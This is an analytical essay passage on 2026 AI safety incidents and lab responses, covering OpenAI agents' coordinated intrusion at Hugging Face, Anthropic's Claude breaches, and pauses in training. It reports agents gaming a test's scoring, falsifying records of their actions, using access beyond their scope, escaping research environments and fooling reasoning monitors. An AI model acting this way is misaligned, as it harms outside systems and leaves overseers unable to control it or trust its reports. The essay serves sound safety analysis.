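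METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored their answers, so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks, which the test's developers had not intended.

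According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified material, always on a small scale. This is a bad sign for the fourth link, because a lab depends on these records to find out what its agents did.

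METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the earlier warning signs in training. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Its report is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped them sooner.

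The intrusion was a failure of both alignment and security. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, so staff could have seen the problem growing. The model's scale does not suggest a jump, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, to a lesser extent.

However, the agents did things together that METR thinks none could have done alone. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a given weakness. If 1,200 agents search independently and share what they find, there is a 70% chance that they all learn of it (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). A lab that had tested only single agents would not expect this, and it can happen without a new model.

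### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume separately. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI said it did this because of the intrusion and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

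Only the second reason comes from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not say the framework required the pause. It wrote that it needed a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI was more cautious than its rules clearly required, but nobody could have predicted from those rules how long the pause would last.

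OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for "more evidence of alignment" in smaller ones. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI had not said how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not check whether it had met its own condition.

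Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long the delay. Axios saw no assurance that labs would do so, and noted that several people who led safety work at OpenAI had recently left.

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, OpenAI had to stop again because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

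This time OpenAI gave clearer grounds for resuming. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

That is a modest standard, given that the agents in July had kept working on their tasks for days. The grounds also concern containment far more than alignment. Stronger containment makes an escape less likely to succeed, but it doesn't show that the model has become less likely to attempt one. The Straits Times adds that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the well-known incidents are not the only ones.

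The September pause also went further than OpenAI's written rules. The company's August monitoring rules called for pausing the activity behind a serious alert, not nearly all frontier training. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training on 28 September, three days before the restart, and was still working on a framework to make them a rule.

Together, the two pauses lasted 25 days, roughly a seventh of the time effective compute takes to quadruple at 15-fold annual growth. They gave OpenAI time to repair its test environments, but hardly enough to develop and check a new alignment method.

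The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits OpenAI's plan better, because the lab found a fault through its own tests and acted before the public could use the model. In those tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and OpenAI dropped the public release it had planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

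However, the fault was probably not new, because the UK AI Security Institute had already seen GPT-6 Astra attack simulated targets outside its assignment. If this was the same tendency, OpenAI's corrections had not removed it from the next model. Without comparable scores for both models, nobody outside the company can tell whether the tendency had become stronger or weaker.

### Anthropic's restricted release

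In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and used it for defensive work instead. In the model's system card, Anthropic said it made this decision because of the large increase in capabilities, and reported "a striking leap" in scores over Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a jump in capability in 2026, but the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic compared the model with its predecessor, not with a forecast based on inputs. METR estimated that the model's time horizon was close to the existing trend, but the tasks were too short to measure it well. A much larger training run could also produce a striking leap without breaking the continuity assumption.

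Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The policy does require the company, when it releases a significantly more capable model, to publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis in its latest Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do this. If that is right, Anthropic voluntarily took a demanding precaution but missed a much easier one that it had promised.

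About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block prohibited cyber activity. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it the best publicly available model and noticed a "step change" in how much it could help him. The earlier restriction therefore gave Anthropic a short period to prepare for wider access.

### The breaches Anthropic found in its records

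Anthropic discovered intrusions by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the company that built the tests had mistakenly left the connection open.

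The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

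In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, mainly because Claude had written that it thought the systems were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this judgement, concluding that it had put too much trust in what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

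In another incident, an internal research model stopped attacking as soon as it concluded that its target was real. When researchers reran the incident, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks the first stop may have been luck.

The open connection was an ordinary security lapse, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened without it. The models' use of the connection was an alignment failure, though Anthropic doesn't consider it a new kind because it had described milder forms in earlier system cards. The result for the third link is mixed, because faults in earlier models resembled the later ones but gave little idea of how serious those would be.

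Anthropic responded by pausing external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which a model trains) for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed with new safeguards, including a monitor that detects escape attempts as they happen. Some environments stayed paused until staff could review them.

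Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the slowdown only after the fact. The company presented the pauses as choices to put safety ahead of speed and did not cite a rule that required them.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had caught some problems without outside help. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. But some human reviewers dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer.

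Both labs think training environments in which models could cheat contributed to the summer's incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments of this kind. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports this explanation, though Anthropic does not believe cheating in training was the only cause.

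### What kind of failure each case was

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The restricted access fits Google DeepMind's preference for gradual release, but companies also limit access for commercial reasons or because they are short of computing power. The launch alone doesn't show whether anything about the model surprised Google, or whether Google would stop training if something did.

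| Case | Who noticed first | Response | Did a written rule require it? | Most likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and resumed work in stages | OpenAI had a response plan but later had to clarify when to escalate | Alignment and security |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI, for Astra's capability | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Partly, if Astra was Critical | Undecided for Astra |
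| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | 11 days | Not on that scale | Security, and probably alignment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release | Unclear | Alignment |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | No general release | No | Possibly a jump |
| Anthropic's breaches, January to July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Paused riskier training for several weeks | None cited | Alignment and security |
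| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Unclear | Restricted first access | Unclear | Undecided |

Most of the cases involve alignment, and none is clearly a jump. But the labs publish much more about what their agents did than about the inputs behind each model, so outsiders would find a jump harder to identify than a security lapse. A model could also suddenly gain the ability to exploit a lapse, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

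After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic allows for this by running for an initial eight weeks and letting METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees about confidential matters.

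### Two readings of the same record

On the more hopeful reading, events went roughly as expected under the iterative approach. Models showed dangerous faults while they could still do only limited damage, and the labs learned from those faults. OpenAI says that the intrusion exposed limited private data at Hugging Face and did not affect its own customers' data. The agents wrote down much of their reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct what happened. Some agents refused to join the attack.

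There is also some evidence that the corrections worked. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a model with a 30% chance of such an action per run would still have a 97% chance of taking one at least once in ten independent runs.

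The less hopeful reading puts more weight on how the labs discovered the incidents. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did. Anthropic looked for its own intrusions because a competitor had reported one, and its first search missed the oldest. The responses went beyond the written rules or came before the labs had written them. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

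The record supports the first reading about the faults and the second reading about the labs. Continuity gives a reason to expect warning signs, and there were many. It gives no reason to expect that the people who see the signs will tell the people who can stop the work, and at OpenAI they did not communicate this effectively. Better communication would fix that problem, and both labs now have monitors that can interrupt an agent.

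The new monitors may not be enough for a more capable system. OpenAI's estimate that they would have given more than a day's warning in July depends on how fast the agents worked. If agents took the same steps ten times as fast, a day's warning would shrink to about two and a half hours. At fifty times the speed, it would be 29 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes staff have to rule out a false alarm.

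The monitors would also have to recognise misbehaviour. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But another set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. A more capable model might be more convincing, and a review afterwards would come too late to stop one that could do irreparable damage.

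Nobody can estimate from these cases how often labs catch serious faults. The public learns of a fault only if the lab discloses it or someone else finds it, so the count leaves out faults that everybody missed. A lab could get a better estimate by staging harmless escapes without telling the staff on duty. If the staff stopped 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. In the earlier calculation, at least one of the first three links fails in 27% of steps. With catch rates in that range, the chance of an uncaught failure over ten steps is between about 3% and 60%.
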